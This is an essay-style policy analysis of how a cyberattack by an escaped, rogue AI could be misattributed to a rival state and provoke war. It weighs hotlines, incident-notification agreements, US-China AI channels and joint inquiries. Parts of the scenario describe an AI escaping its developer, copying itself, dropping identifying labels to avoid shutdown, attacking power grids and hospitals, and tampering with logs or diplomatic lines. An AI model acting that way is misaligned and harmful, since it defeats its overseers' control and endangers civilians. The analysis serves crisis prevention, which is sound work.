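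Voters do not decide on nuclear alerts, so how officials and experts behave in wargames also matters. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players to test whether cyber threats to nuclear command systems lead to escalation. The greater danger came from players' overconfidence in their own cyber weapons, which encouraged aggressive attacks on the other side's forces. Fear about their own side's weaknesses did not push players straight to a nuclear first strike. In the blackout, this suggests that State C is more dangerous when it thinks it has found the culprit and can disarm it than when it is frightened and unsure.

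Research on public attitudes to autonomous weapons has mostly addressed other questions. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a military intervention. That finding concerns the use of such weapons, whereas State C's citizens would be reacting to an attack by one. None of these experiments tested how people would respond to an attack that no human had ordered.

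Leaders might also ask an AI for advice. A commentary in AI Frontiers describes a King's College London study in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises. The commentary argues that no leader would let an AI make that decision, and that misperception, arms races and faster weapons are more realistic dangers. A war that a rogue AI starts through misattribution fits that view well, because people would make every decision to escalate.

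### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to war

The sceptics' best evidence is the historical record. Governments have endured decades of hacking, including sabotage of power grids and nuclear facilities, and have hardly ever responded with military force. Schneider reviews wargames, surveys, statistical studies of cyber incidents and research on hacking during wars. All suggest that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises, and some suggest that they can calm crises.

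Researchers give several reasons why a cyberattack might not lead to war. Its physical effects are usually limited and temporary. Attackers also find it hard to gain and keep access to a particular system, which makes hacking a clumsy way to coerce anyone. Cyberattacks seem to provoke less emotion than bombs. Civilian and military networks are so interdependent that an attacker may harm itself. According to War on the Rocks, rivals also fear retaliation and have tacitly learned which operations would go too far.

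Uncertainty about who carried out an attack can help a leader who does not want to fight. The book *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* argues that slow attribution gives governments time, because nobody expects them to retaliate before they know who was responsible, and tempers may cool in the meantime. In the Solar Sunrise case, investigators first suspected Iraq but found within three weeks that a few teenagers were responsible.

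Leaders have also chosen limited responses even when they had better excuses to use force. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia responded by making economic threats and flooding websites with traffic, according to the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019). After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, the United States launched a limited cyber operation instead of air strikes.

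An experiment with 800 people, reported by The Monkey Cage (2018), found similar restraint. When they had to respond to a crisis, about 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent escalatory offensive options.

Much of this evidence concerns governments that used hacking as a mild response. It shows that governments can use cyber operations instead of bombs, but it is weaker evidence of how a government would react to a sudden blackout of its own cities. The record also contains few cyberattacks that clearly killed many people, and in the surveys, deaths increased support for air strikes the most.

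*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) argues that the effect of cyber operations also depends on the state of relations between countries, and that researchers have wrongly treated it as constant. In fairly peaceful times, such as most of the period since 1991, cyber operations relieve pressure by giving leaders an alternative to deadly force. In an acute crisis, they become more likely to provoke a war. If Healey and Jervis are right, the lack of escalation in peaceful decades is a poor guide to what would happen in the next confrontation over Taiwan, though it is a good guide to the next ordinary year.

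RAND's *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War* (2025), which considers AI in general, describes several possible routes to war but concludes that AI will probably not cause one. A cyberattack by a rogue AI would still lead to war only if leaders chose to escalate, and they have held back after many other cyberattacks.

### How a rogue AI differs from past hackers

Time to investigate is most useful when the attack is over, or at least when waiting does little harm, but a rogue AI may keep attacking. *Military AI Cyber Agents* points out that an out-of-control robot weapon eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition, so it resembles an industrial accident. Software needs neither, and it can copy itself to new machines. If more of State C's hospitals lose power every day, its leaders will find it much harder to wait three weeks for investigators.

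A rogue AI is also not party to the tacit understandings between rival states. State hackers may leave a nuclear radar alone because they know how the other side would interpret an intrusion. The AI may not recognise that the radar is more sensitive than other targets, and a threat of retaliation against State A would not deter it.

State C could not negotiate a settlement with State A in the usual way. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises James Fearon's theory that rational states fight mainly because they hide information from each other or cannot trust each other's promises. Both problems would arise here, because State A could not easily prove that it lacked control of the AI and could not credibly promise to stop attacks it did not control.

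Suppose State C threatens to bomb State A's cyber headquarters unless the blackouts end by midnight, and they continue. This could be evidence that State A is innocent, though State C's leaders may see it as defiance. If State A was guilty, the probability that the blackouts would continue might be 0.5. It might be 0.9 if the AI was rogue, because the blackouts could then continue whatever State A wanted. If State C initially thought the two explanations equally likely, it should lower its probability of State A's guilt from 0.5 to 0.36. A government that had never considered a rogue AI would instead become more convinced of State A's guilt.

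Some features of a rogue AI make war less likely. It would probably damage systems in many countries, including State A, so the damage would look less like an attack by a state. It would not make territorial demands. Unlike a government or terrorist group trying to start a war, an AI with no political aim would not wait for a crisis, so most incidents would happen in calm times.

The probabilities in the earlier table give a rough idea of how much this helps. If two rivals spend 2 per cent of their time in acute crisis and the AI breaks in at a random time, the average risk of a strike is about 0.8 per cent per serious incident, and crises account for about 28 per cent of that risk. But an AI that persists for months is more likely to be active when a crisis begins, which would reduce this protection.

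The total risk grows with the number of incidents. If each serious incident had a 0.8 per cent chance of leading to a strike, ten would bring the total risk to about 8 per cent and 50 to about 34 per cent. These figures assume that the incidents are independent and that nobody learns from them. But governments that had correctly identified a few rogue AIs would probably be slower to suspect each other the next time, whereas a false accusation that led to deaths could make every later blackout more dangerous.

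## Can hotlines and incident agreements prevent a mistaken response?

A message from State A in the first hours could stop State C from mobilising against the wrong enemy. This can work only if State A knows its company has lost control and is willing to report it, and if State C answers and takes the message seriously. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. By mid-November, neither had publicly explained who would answer it or what counts as an incident.

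### What the Cold War agreements did

A hotline carries messages between states, and a notification agreement obliges a state to send them. A conduct agreement sets rules of behaviour so that accidents happen less often and look less like attacks.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments agreed to install a direct link, which became known as the hotline. It carried typed text because translators can work carefully on a written message and nobody has to reply immediately. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow what the aircraft were for, since Soviet officers could have thought the United States was joining the war.

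But a hotline does not oblige a state to use it. India had one with Pakistan in 2022 and did not use it to explain its stray missile.

The closest model for an agreement on rogue AI incidents is the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each side must notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or other unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. The state whose weapon is involved must try to make it harmless. Each side must also report signs of interference with its missile-warning systems if these could create the same risk. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, either side may ask the other for information.

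In the blackout, the word "unexplained" in a similar AI agreement would mean that State A could not delay its message until engineers understood how the AI had escaped. State C could also start the conversation itself, and might have to if it noticed the attack before State A's company did.

One weakness in the comparison is that governments own and keep count of their nuclear weapons, whereas State A's AI belongs to a company. Requiring governments to notify each other would therefore achieve little unless companies also had to report to their governments.

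American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other, sometimes colliding, before the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. They agreed to keep a safe distance, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. Their navies also met every year to review incidents. The rules made behaviour easier to interpret, because a captain who aimed his guns at another ship was now knowingly breaking a rule.

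A similar AI rule might require developers to label their agents' internet traffic. A label beginning with "oai" helped outside researchers link OpenAI to the requests sent to the US Department of Education. But an AI trying to avoid a shutdown could drop its label, so this rule would work best for careless agents.

In January 1998, the United States and China signed a looser agreement called the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It set up regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air but contained no rules for encounters. The two militaries added those rules in 2014. Regular meetings help officers get to know each other, but they don't provide a way to reach someone at any hour in an emergency.

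### Calls that nobody answered

The US-China record is discouraging. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh report in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after two crises. The first was in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in what Washington called a mistake. The second was in April 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24-member American crew for 11 days after its emergency landing.

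In early February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China said it was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course, and the US government called it a spy balloon. After an American fighter shot it down, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. Elmgren and Koh note that China also left the Defense Telephone Link, the line between the two militaries, unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. The link needs 48 hours' notice for a call, which would be too slow for the blackout even if both sides wanted to talk.

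The balloon case resembles a rogue AI incident in some ways. An uncrewed Chinese balloon entered American airspace, and Beijing claimed the entry was unintentional. It gave that explanation only after American officials had disclosed the balloon, and by then few people in Washington were inclined to accept it.

A government might leave a hotline call unanswered because that is an easy way to show anger. China cancelled several sets of military talks in retaliation for Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The official on duty may also have no authority to say anything until the country's leaders have agreed on a position, and silence is safer for that official than a wrong answer. A common explanation for Beijing's reluctance to use crisis lines is that it thinks they encourage American forces to operate close to China by making this less risky. A state harmed by a rogue AI might similarly feel that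 a hotline lets foreign developers be careless.

In all of these cases, the side that felt wronged did not answer. In the blackout, that side would be State C, which might not answer even if State A had an excellent explanation.

None of these silences led to war. Diplomats kept talking through embassies and ended the Hainan crisis in less than two weeks. State C may be unable to wait that long if the AI is still damaging its power grid.

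A channel can prevent a mistaken response only if four things happen. The table gives an illustrative probability for each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| What has to happen | Hotline alone | With improvements | What improves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A learns of the escape in time | 0.5 | 0.8 | Companies have to report quickly to their government |
| State A sends a message | 0.6 | 0.8 | A duty to notify |
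| State C answers | 0.7 | 0.9 | Regular practice between the same officials |
| The message changes State C's decision | 0.5 | 0.7 | Details that State C can check |
| All four (the product) | 0.11 | 0.40 | |

On these figures, a hotline alone would prevent about one in nine or ten mistaken responses. The four improvements together would almost quadruple that share, though none of them would double it alone.

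### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, without reaching an agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment would not help much if a rogue AI broke into the data link of an early-warning radar, because humans might then make the decision based on bad information.

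The subject came up again at the Beijing summit in May 2026, where the delegations discussed guardrails for AI and planned a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September, economic officials meeting in New York discussed early warnings of AI threats (Hürriyet Daily News, *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, apparently counting only talks under that mechanism (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

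Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments published nearly identical texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote that the countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". Both governments also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

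The difference in names could cause trouble in a crisis, because officials who took "superintelligence" in its usual, narrower sense could argue that an incident involving an ordinary agent in a power grid was not an SI incident.

The Chinese and US militaries may also improve their crisis communications. China's foreign ministry said the two governments would sign a memorandum on the subject, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

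On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified or what should happen after an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, a government could misread a technical event as an attack.

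The Chinese side may want firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (roughly "What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, cites a person involved in China's negotiations and says the planned topics included which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. It also calls for the two sides to agree on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what it must share and what happens if it doesn't comply.

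It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua's account does not mention the incident channel, a round of the dialogue, or an agreement on guardrails reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On 24 November, a caption in an article by Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (roughly "What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count their conversation there as the exchange.

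*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December and describes new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. An incident channel requires much less of them than joint action, which may be why they could agree on it.

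### Three designs for an AI agreement

In 2021 the American researchers Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, to cover military machines that act with some independence. A captain who sees a drone turn sharply towards his ship cannot tell whether an officer ordered the turn or the drone's software initiated it. Agreed rules for such encounters would make dangerous manoeuvres less common and give both sides a standard for judging them.

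The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, has published two other designs. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue based on the 1998 maritime consultations. The two governments would use it to develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, both military and civilian. Godek and Elmgren argue that Washington and Beijing can keep such a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in the talks.

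Elmgren and Koh propose something smaller, a voluntary channel for sharing urgent technical facts. It would cover malfunctions, misuse by non-state groups, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. They suggest the US State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. On the Chinese end, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's leading AI regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because military channels are especially likely to close during political disputes.

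| Design | What governments would do | Use in the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre's autonomous incidents agreement | Follow rules for military machines that meet each other | Little, unless the AI was running drones or ships |
| Godek and Elmgren's dialogue | Meet regularly, agree definitions and procedures, review incidents | State C would know whom to call and what to ask, and could review the case later |
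| Elmgren and Koh's channel | Send urgent technical facts if they choose to | Could bring help within hours, if State C treats the blackout as a shared problem |

These designs would work well together because definitions written in the dialogue could be used on the channel in an emergency. The September agreement combines a dialogue with a channel, so as written it resembles the institute's two proposals.

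A harder choice is whether notification should be voluntary. A voluntary channel is easier to agree on. Elmgren and Koh worry that China could demand concessions in return for taking part, and think the best protection is for both governments to feel roughly equally threatened by AI. They see some signs of this in China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and in the US government's increased oversight of the most advanced models.

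But a government that has lost control of an AI has strong reasons to stay silent, and a voluntary channel doesn't change them. If State A had a duty to notify, State C could object to its silence without proving who ordered the attack. The duty might still fail, as India's duty to inform Pakistan did in 2022. A reasonable compromise would require states to report a few extreme events, such as an AI attacking another country's power grid, and keep all other reports voluntary.

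The definition of an incident also affects how much practice officials get with the hotline. Elmgren and Koh define it as a discrete event in which an AI's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The blackout meets this definition, but the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would not. If officials waited for incidents that serious, they might first use the hotline during a major emergency. The proposal therefore includes regular non-emergency exchanges, and minor break-ins like the Australian one would be good cases to discuss in them.

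### Should the channel exclude attacks by states?

Elmgren and Koh would leave "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" to other mechanisms and keep attribution out of the channel altogether. Engineers could then exchange addresses and logs without their governments conceding anything. The channel would also be more likely to stay in use, because both sides would probably abandon one that mostly carried accusations.

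The exclusion is a problem when it is unclear who caused the incident. Suppose State C's president blames State A for the blackout on television. State C's officials could then decide that the incident no longer belongs in the channel, because State C has attributed it to a state. If they do, State A's engineers would have no agreed way to send their list of the AI's accounts, which could have helped correct the mistaken accusation.

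The word "clearly" leaves some room, since an attack of unknown origin is not clearly anyone's. But officials under pressure often feel more certain than they should. It would be safer to use the channel whenever an AI system appears to be involved and the harm is serious and ongoing, because neither side has to interpret those facts much. The 1971 agreement did something similar by including unexplained incidents.

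Governments could also agree that sending or accepting a message does not count as an admission, or as agreement with the other side's account. They could agree to keep the line open after a public accusation, even if ambassadors have gone home.

A guilty State A would also benefit from these rules, because it could stay on the line, pretend to help and learn how much State C knew. State C can limit this risk by sending only the information needed to stop the AI, such as the addresses it is using, and withholding intelligence about State A's government. The ban on arguing about blame is therefore worth keeping, but the exclusion of incidents that one side has already blamed on the other should be removed.

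A hotline between two countries, such as a US-China channel, would also not reach a third country that hosted the computers, as State B does here. Unless State B has its own contact point, State A and State C could agree completely about what was happening and still be unable to switch anything off.

### What the first message should contain

State A's first message should be short enough to write in a few minutes and useful even to a reader who does not trust it.

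| Part of the message | What State A could write | What State C could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | "AI incident under way. Our duty officer is on this number." | Call back by another route to confirm |
| Event | "A model made by a company here is running out of control on computers in State B. It may have caused your power failures." | Compare this with what its engineers see |
| Orders | "No authority in State A ordered this." | Very little now, but hold State A to it later |
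| Identification | Fingerprints of the model's files, network addresses, account names | Search its own networks and block the addresses |
| Action taken | "The company closed the account at 02:40." | Check whether the attacks changed after 02:40 |
| Unknowns | "We do not know how it escaped or how many copies exist." | Keep searching after finding the first copy |
| Military posture | "Our forces remain at normal readiness." | Check with satellites and other intelligence |
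| Requests | "Please preserve your logs and keep a link open to our engineers." | Agree, or agree in part |
| Next message | "We will write again at 06:00, even if we have learned nothing." | Treat a missed message as a sign of trouble |

The admission of ignorance spares State A from having to revise its story later, as India did after its missile launch.

The message leaves out compensation and fault because lawyers would want to argue over the wording, and the delay could do more harm than careful wording would prevent. Governments could avoid this delay by approving a template before a crisis. Elmgren and Koh suggest building one from existing material, such as the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents.

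If State C notices the attack first, its message would be mostly questions. It could describe the AI's behaviour, give the addresses, and ask whether State A recognises the model and can stop it. It should also give a deadline for a reply. Asking does not commit State C to believing anything, and a prompt and useful reply would be some evidence of State A's innocence.

### If State C does not believe the message

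A guilty government could send the same denial, so State C has good reason to doubt it. But much of the message is useful whether or not State C believes the denial. For example, State C can test a list of the AI's addresses by blocking them on one part of the grid and checking whether that helps to stop the attacks there.

The result is also evidence about State A. Suppose State C thinks it equally likely that State A ordered the blackout and that the AI was rogue. An innocent State A might have a 0.7 chance of providing a list that works, since its engineers may not know every address. A guilty State A might have only a 0.1 chance, because a good list would ruin its attack. If the list works, the probability that State A is guilty falls from 0.5 to about 0.13.

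This test has limits. A list that arrives on the third day should count for less, just as a late warning should. A guilty State A could also include the addresses of State C's own hospitals, hoping State C would cut them off, so State C should check before it blocks anything important. If doubts remain after the power is back, the two governments may need investigators they both trust.

A message can also fail because it reaches the wrong people. State C's technical staff might be convinced within an hour while its president, who has heard only from the intelligence services, orders a mobilisation. The channel's staff therefore need a way to reach the leaders directly, and the leaders need to know beforehand that it exists.

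### If the AI is on the line

Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise expected a rogue AI to have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. An AI with access to the hotline could listen to the engineers' plans, forge a threat from State A, or cut the connection so that each side thought the other was refusing to talk.

The 1963 hotline offers some protection against the first two. It enciphered messages with random keys on paper tape. Each government delivered its keys to the other through its embassy, and neither used a key twice. No AI, however capable, can read or convincingly forge such a message without the keys. A modern line could use hand-delivered keys and machines that never connect to the internet. Typed messages are also safer than voice or video calls, because an AI can imitate a president's face and voice.

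If the AI has altered the company's logs, State A's officials could unknowingly send false details over a secure, encrypted line. State A should say where each important fact came from and confirm the most important ones with evidence the AI could not have reached, such as a cloud provider's bills or an engineer's inspection of the machines.

Backup communication routes help only if they are independent of each other. If an AI has a 0.2 chance of compromising each of three independent routes, it has a 0.008 chance of compromising all three. If all three depend on the same telephone company, the chance could be close to 0.2. Having an ambassador walk to the foreign ministry with a message is slow, but it is about as independent of the network as a route can be.

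The AI could still cut the line, and each side could take the silence as hostile. Operators of the 1963 hotline sent test messages every hour, so they would soon have noticed a break. State A and State C could do the same and agree that if a test message is missed, each government will send someone from its embassy to ask why before it raises its military alert.

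## Who could investigate an AI incident so that rival states believe the result?

No international body has the power to investigate the blackout, and plans for one that would trace cyberattacks have failed. Rival states are most likely to believe an inquiry if both take part and outsiders can check the evidence. Such inquiries take months, so State C would have to make its first decisions without the findings. A narrower technical check could produce results within days, but only if governments and AI companies had prepared for it.

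The evidence is divided between governments that distrust each other. State A's company holds the model and the records of its instructions, and State A's intelligence services know whether they ordered an attack. State C holds the logs from its power grid and perhaps some intercepted messages, which it may not want to show anyone. If each state investigates alone, it can reach a conclusion that the other rejects.

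The American battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour in February 1898, killing more than 260 people. A US Navy inquiry blamed a mine, though it named no culprit, while a Spanish inquiry concluded that the explosion had started inside the ship. The United States had turned down Spain's offer of a joint inquiry, and by late April the two countries were at war. In 1976 a study led by the American admiral Hyman Rickover found that a fire in a coal bunker had probably caused the explosion.

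### Who accepted past inquiries

The year after the war that followed the sinking of the *Maine*, governments agreed in The Hague on rules for international commissions of inquiry. Shany and Schmitt (2020) recount in *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* that Fyodor Martens, the Russian diplomat who proposed the commissions, hoped they would counter inflammatory falsehoods and give states time to settle disputes.

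In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers in the North Sea after mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Britain and Russia agreed to let five admirals, one from each country and three from elsewhere, decide who was responsible. The admirals found that no torpedo boats had been there, but added that their findings did not discredit the Russian commander's military qualities or humanity. Russia paid compensation.

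| Inquiry | Evidence available | Who ran it | Time to main finding | Did the accused state accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea shooting, 1904 | Witnesses from both sides | Britain, Russia and three other countries | Four months | Yes |
| Sinking of the Cheonan, 2010 | The wreck and parts of a torpedo | South Korea, with experts from four friendly countries | Eight weeks | No |
| Flight MH17, 2014 | Wreckage in a war zone, intercepted calls, photographs | Five countries, led by the Netherlands | 26 months to name the launch site | No |
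| Sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, Syria, 2017 | Samples and witnesses, but no visit to the town | The UN and the chemical weapons inspectors | Almost seven months | No |
| Ordinary air accident | Wreckage and flight recorders | The country where it happened, with others taking part | 30 days for a first report, a year for the full one if possible | Usually, since it assigns no blame |

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating air accidents. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation. The countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft can each send a representative, who may examine the wreckage and comment on the draft report. The investigation's only aim is to prevent another accident. If governments adapted these rules to AI, State C would lead, and State A could send a representative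 as the country that built the model, as could State D as the operator's home country.

The aviation rules work badly when the country leading the investigation is also the suspect. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people, and Iran denied it for three days. Iran led the official investigation because the crash was on its territory, and Canada and Ukraine rejected its final report as inadequate.

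In July 2014, a missile destroyed MH17, a Malaysian airliner with 298 people on board, over eastern Ukraine. A joint team of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine traced the missile launcher to a Russian army brigade. Russia, which had already vetoed a proposed UN tribunal, denied this. Malaysia's prime minister also called the case against Russia political, although Malaysia belonged to the team. But a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence in 2022. The team suspended its work in 2023, still unable to identify the crew that fired the missile. In 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible.

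The inquiry into the sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan, which killed 46 sailors, was much faster. Experts from South Korea, the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden matched torpedo parts from the seabed to drawings in a North Korean sales brochure. North Korea denied the attack and asked to send its own inspectors, but South Korea refused. China did not accept the finding that North Korea was responsible, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming the attacker.

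*Stateless Attribution*, a RAND study (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), argues that people generally believed the MH17 and Cheonan findings because the teams were international and published convincing technical details. For MH17, the independent research group Bellingcat also used public sources to confirm the findings and make them more precise. The study's account seems right about MH17 but seems to overstate how widely the Cheonan findings were believed, since that team convinced South Korea's friends but not North Korea's main ally.

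The inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria had the best claim to neutrality. In 2015 the Security Council, including Russia, voted unanimously to create a joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The team blamed some attacks on Syria's government, a Russian ally, and others on Islamic State. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in October 2017, two days before the team blamed Syria for the Khan Shaykhun attack, and vetoed it twice more that November. In June 2018, as Shany and Schmitt describe, the members of the chemical weapons treaty authorised the OPCW itself to help identify attackers. No country has a veto in the OPCW, so an AI inquiry would also be safer from a veto under a treaty body like this than under the Security Council.

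In all three cases the investigators blamed a state or its ally. If the AI was rogue, the inquiry would clear State A, and State C would have to accept an unwelcome result, perhaps after mobilising its forces. State C is more likely to accept it if its own experts have seen the evidence. State A also has more reason to cooperate than Russia or North Korea had, because an honest inquiry could end the suspicion against it.

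### Why nobody created a cyber investigator

In 2014 writers at the Atlantic Council proposed a council of states that would investigate cyberattacks and settle the resulting disputes. In 2016 Microsoft suggested a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, including experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council. In a later paper, *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online*, Microsoft instead proposed a non-governmental body that drew on technology firms' expertise. Governments could assist it but could not veto its reports.

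The most detailed plan comes from a Microsoft-funded study by Davis and colleagues. Their Global Cyber Attribution Consortium would have 20 to 40 experts from companies, universities and research organisations. Teams, often of fewer than ten, would examine the evidence. They would work separately at first, then look for a consensus, publish any dissent and state how confident they were. The accused could respond before publication. The consortium would not recommend punishment.

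Davis and colleagues excluded governments from their consortium because governments often rely on evidence they will not publish, have political reasons to shape the findings, and might steer the consortium away from cases that could expose their own hacking. But without governments, the consortium would lack their intelligence. After the Sony Pictures hack, for example, a coalition of security companies published evidence linking the attack to the Lazarus group but stopped short of saying that North Korea's government was behind it. Davis and colleagues accept that their consortium would sometimes have to stop short of naming a government too. They also did not settle how it would be funded.

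Shany and Schmitt held workshops with officials, lawyers and technical experts to find out why none of these plans had succeeded. The main reason was that the states with the strongest cyber forces saw little need for help, because they could already trace attacks, rally allies and retaliate. Some also valued the freedom that legal ambiguity gave them. Participants thought the Atlantic Council's plan was too ambitious and easy to politicise. Some distrusted Microsoft's commercial motives. RAND's plan offered governments little influence over the consortium.

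There has been some limited progress. The CyberPeace Institute, set up in 2019 by Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation, publishes information that can help others trace attacks. The UN now has a permanent forum for diplomatic negotiations on cyber security, which held its first substantive session in July 2026, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. The forum has no investigators. Chinese and American researchers warned in a joint study for the Carnegie Endowment that disagreements over public attribution were increasingly harming relations between their countries.

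Shany and Schmitt argue that small and medium-sized states would gain most from an investigator, because many lack the skills or intelligence to trace an attack and need other countries' support to respond. A rogue AI could give powerful states a reason to want an investigator too. The United States may be able to accuse a foreign hacker on its own, but it might need help to convince China that an American company's AI had acted without orders.

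Under RAND's plan, only a victim could bring a case to the consortium, because most of the evidence of an ordinary hack is on the victim's network. For AI incidents, the accused state should be able to request an inquiry too, because in a case like the blackout, much of the evidence that could clear State A is in its own company's records.

### The evidence an AI inquiry would need

The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a discussion of serious AI incidents among 36 experts from 12 countries, held in London in December 2025. Investigators often cannot determine which AI system was involved, how it had been modified or where else it might be running. Contracts usually stop developers and their customers from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly say the fault lay elsewhere.

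| Evidence | Who has it | Question it answers about the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from the power grid | State C | What did the AI do, and from which addresses? |
| Copies of the rented machines' disks and memory | The cloud provider in State B | Was the AI running there, and what was it working on? |
| The model's parameters | State A's company | Is this the company's model, or an altered version of it? |
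| Instructions, accounts and payments | State A's company and the engineering firm in State D | Who started the AI, and what did they ask for? |
| Results of earlier tests | State A's company | Had the model escaped before, and did the company know? |
| Military and intelligence orders | State A's government | Did an official order or approve the attack? |

Preserving this evidence can conflict with stopping the AI. If State B's engineers cut the power, they erase the machines' memory, which may include the AI's latest instructions. Where possible, they should disconnect the machines from the network, copy their memory and then switch them off.

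Investigators can match the AI to a model by computing a hash of its files. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if even one number in the file changes. If the hash of a file found in State B matches the hash of the company's file, the two files are almost certainly identical. If somebody has trained the model further, the hashes will differ, and investigators will have to compare the parameters. If the AI was using the company's service over the internet, there will be no copy of the model in State B, so investigators will have to match the AI's requests to the company's logs.

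If State A's company had regularly deposited hashes of its model and logs with a neutral organisation before the incident, it would find it much harder to give investigators a different model or edited logs. Investigators could recompute the hashes from what they received and compare them with the deposited ones. The deposits would reveal almost nothing about the model, but they would not prove that the logs were complete.

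The investigators can do the most sensitive work inside the company. For example, they could give the model the engineering firm's original job 100 times on computers with no outside connection, then report only how often it tried to escape. State C would get the result without receiving a copy of a dangerous model. State C could protect its own secrets similarly by letting an agreed investigator read its intercepted messages and say whether they support its accusation. During the MH17 inquiry, American officials let Dutch officials examine secret intelligence about the missile's launch.

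State A's military orders are the hardest evidence to obtain. No government is likely to open all its secret files to a rival, so the most investigators could honestly report might be that the records fit an accident and that they found no sign of an order.

### Proposals for an AI investigator

Recent proposals mostly concern reporting and oversight. The London meeting produced recommendations for shared incident databases, secure channels for sharing information across borders, and better records of the models that companies use internally. Some participants doubted that countries with such different institutions and attitudes to risk would agree on common rules.

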